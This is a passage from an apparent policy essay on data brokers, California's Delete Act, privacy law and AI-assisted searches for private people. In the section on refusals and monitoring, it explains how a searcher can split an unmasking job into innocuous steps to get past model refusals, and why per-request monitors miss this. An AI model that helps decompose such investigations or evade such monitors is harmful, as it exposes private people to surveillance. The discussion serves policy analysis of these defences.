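Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* reports that only about 30% of data brokers had begun processing deletion requests when CalPrivacy's board met in August. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some had registered with false or mistaken details, and Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* notes that independent audits don't start until 2028.

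The law firm Fenwick puts the fine at $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that held records on all 600,000 users and ignored their requests could owe $120 million a day. Actual fines have been far smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia broker that paid $36,400 for registering late, or $200 a day for 182 days.

DROP would not remove Denise's rent case, because brokers may keep information from public records. They must report each refusal and the legal provision they relied on. California's deletion law for businesses in general has also let companies keep data they got from somebody else. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a law that extends deletion to that data from January 2027. A company may keep a list of people who asked for deletion, so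 that their details don't come back with the next batch of data it buys.

Deletion under the Delete Act works least well against the searchers with the most money. Fraud investigators at banks keep much of what they use because the law exempts data covered by federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws, while a freelance reporter who uses a people-search site to trace a witness has no such exemption. Customers who bought a broker's file before the deletion still have it, and CalPrivacy says that brokers' information can reach governments, foreign actors and AI developers.

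### Refusals and monitoring by AI companies

AI companies can train models to refuse to investigate private people and watch for users who try. But in the tests described earlier, refusals stopped very few searches once an agent had broken the job into steps. To unmask heronlake, a searcher might ask a model to summarise some forum posts, then to suggest search terms, then to say which of ten staff pages best fits a description. A recruiter or a novelist might make any of these requests. Lermen and colleagues, who built their own system from steps like these, doubt that AI companies can detect and block such misuse.

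The numbers are against a monitor that judges one request at a time. Suppose that a company handles 10 million requests of this kind a day, and that 1,000 of them belong to secret investigations. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 900 correct alarms and 100,000 false ones. (These figures are invented.)

Monitoring works better when it covers everything an account does over several days. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, but the company saw the pattern and banned the accounts, though a few break-ins had already succeeded. Someone unmasking one person needs far fewer requests than the thousands those hackers sent, and can spread them over several companies.

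Refusals and monitoring don't work on a model that runs on the searcher's own computer. But the model still needs a search engine, so search companies may be better able to notice someone who looks up ten thousand private people in a week.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the company has to examine what all of them write, including people who confide in a chatbot about their drinking. Refusals would also stop Denise from checking on her landlord, or the builder's customers from finding each other. A legislature could ban the tools outright, as the EU has just done with apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports fines of up to €35 million. But those apps have hardly any legitimate use, whereas an agent that compiles a dossier on someone is the same tool people use for ordinary research.

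### Rules on what a searcher may consider

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act limits what a company may put in the reports it sells to lenders, landlords and employers. The company generally has to leave out lawsuits and arrests more than seven years old, and bankruptcies more than ten years old. Convictions have no time limit, and the limits don't apply to reports for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. So a tenant-screening company should have stopped mentioning Denise's 2011 case in 2018. The earlier studies of bankruptcy flags being removed from credit reports show that the bankruptcy limit works, at a small cost to lenders.

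But the Act doesn't cover a search a landlord runs himself, so he can spend $3 on an agent and consider lawsuits of any age.

The EU's AI Act restricts use more directly by banning "social scoring". According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers both private and public bodies, and applies when an AI system rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. A German letting company whose software marked Denise down for what she wrote on a drinking forum would come close to breaking the ban. A landlord who read a summary of her posts and made up his own mind probably would not, because no AI system scored her.

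All such rules are hard to enforce when a search leaves no trace. A landlord can say that he preferred another applicant, and with a hundred to choose from he will usually sound convincing. Regulators could test for discrimination by sending out pairs of invented applicants who match except that one has an old lawsuit that a search would find. Suppose a letting agency calls back 50% of applicants without the lawsuit and 40% of those with it. Regulators would need about 390 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sending that many might be feasible when testing a national chain, but not when testing a landlord with one flat.

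### Limiting access or limiting use

A small increase in the cost of searching stops mass screening but hardly affects anyone with a strong reason to search. The table uses invented numbers to apply the earlier rule that a search is worth at most the chance of a useful finding times the value of that finding.

| Searcher | Chance of a useful finding | Value of the finding | Most a search is worth |
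|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord checking a random applicant | 2% | $500 | $10 |
| Reporter checking a builder after a tip | 20% | $2,000 | $400 |
| Reporter checking every builder in the region | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10 per builder |
| Bank checking a suspected fraudster | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 |

If limits on access raised the price of a search from $3 to $15, the landlord would stop searching, but the reporter with a tip and the bank would continue. The reporter checking every builder would also stop, because the higher price would apply equally to surveys of builders and surveys of tenants. It would not deter a violent ex-partner, who can be stopped only if the address isn't available.

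A rule on use can make that distinction by leaving the builder's lawsuits open to everyone while forbidding the landlord to count a fifteen-year-old lawsuit against a tenant. It also raises fewer free-speech problems, since it governs whom he rents to and leaves him free to publish what he finds. But its effect depends heavily on his chance of being caught. The $3 search stops being worthwhile to him when the expected penalty for acting on a finding exceeds $350, since a 2% chance of the remaining $150 is worth only $3. If one landlord in a thousand is caught, the penalty would have to exceed $350,000. If one in twenty is caught, it would have to exceed $7,000.

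Making searches leave a trace would therefore make rules on use much easier to enforce, and might discourage idle searching, as it did with Norway's tax lists. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires landlords who reject someone because of a bought report to tell that person and name the company that supplied it. A legislature could extend that duty to searches that landlords and employers run themselves. Some would ignore the duty, but a large letting agency would find that harder because its staff would know. Denise would at least hear that the agency had found the complaint, and could send it proof that she settled.
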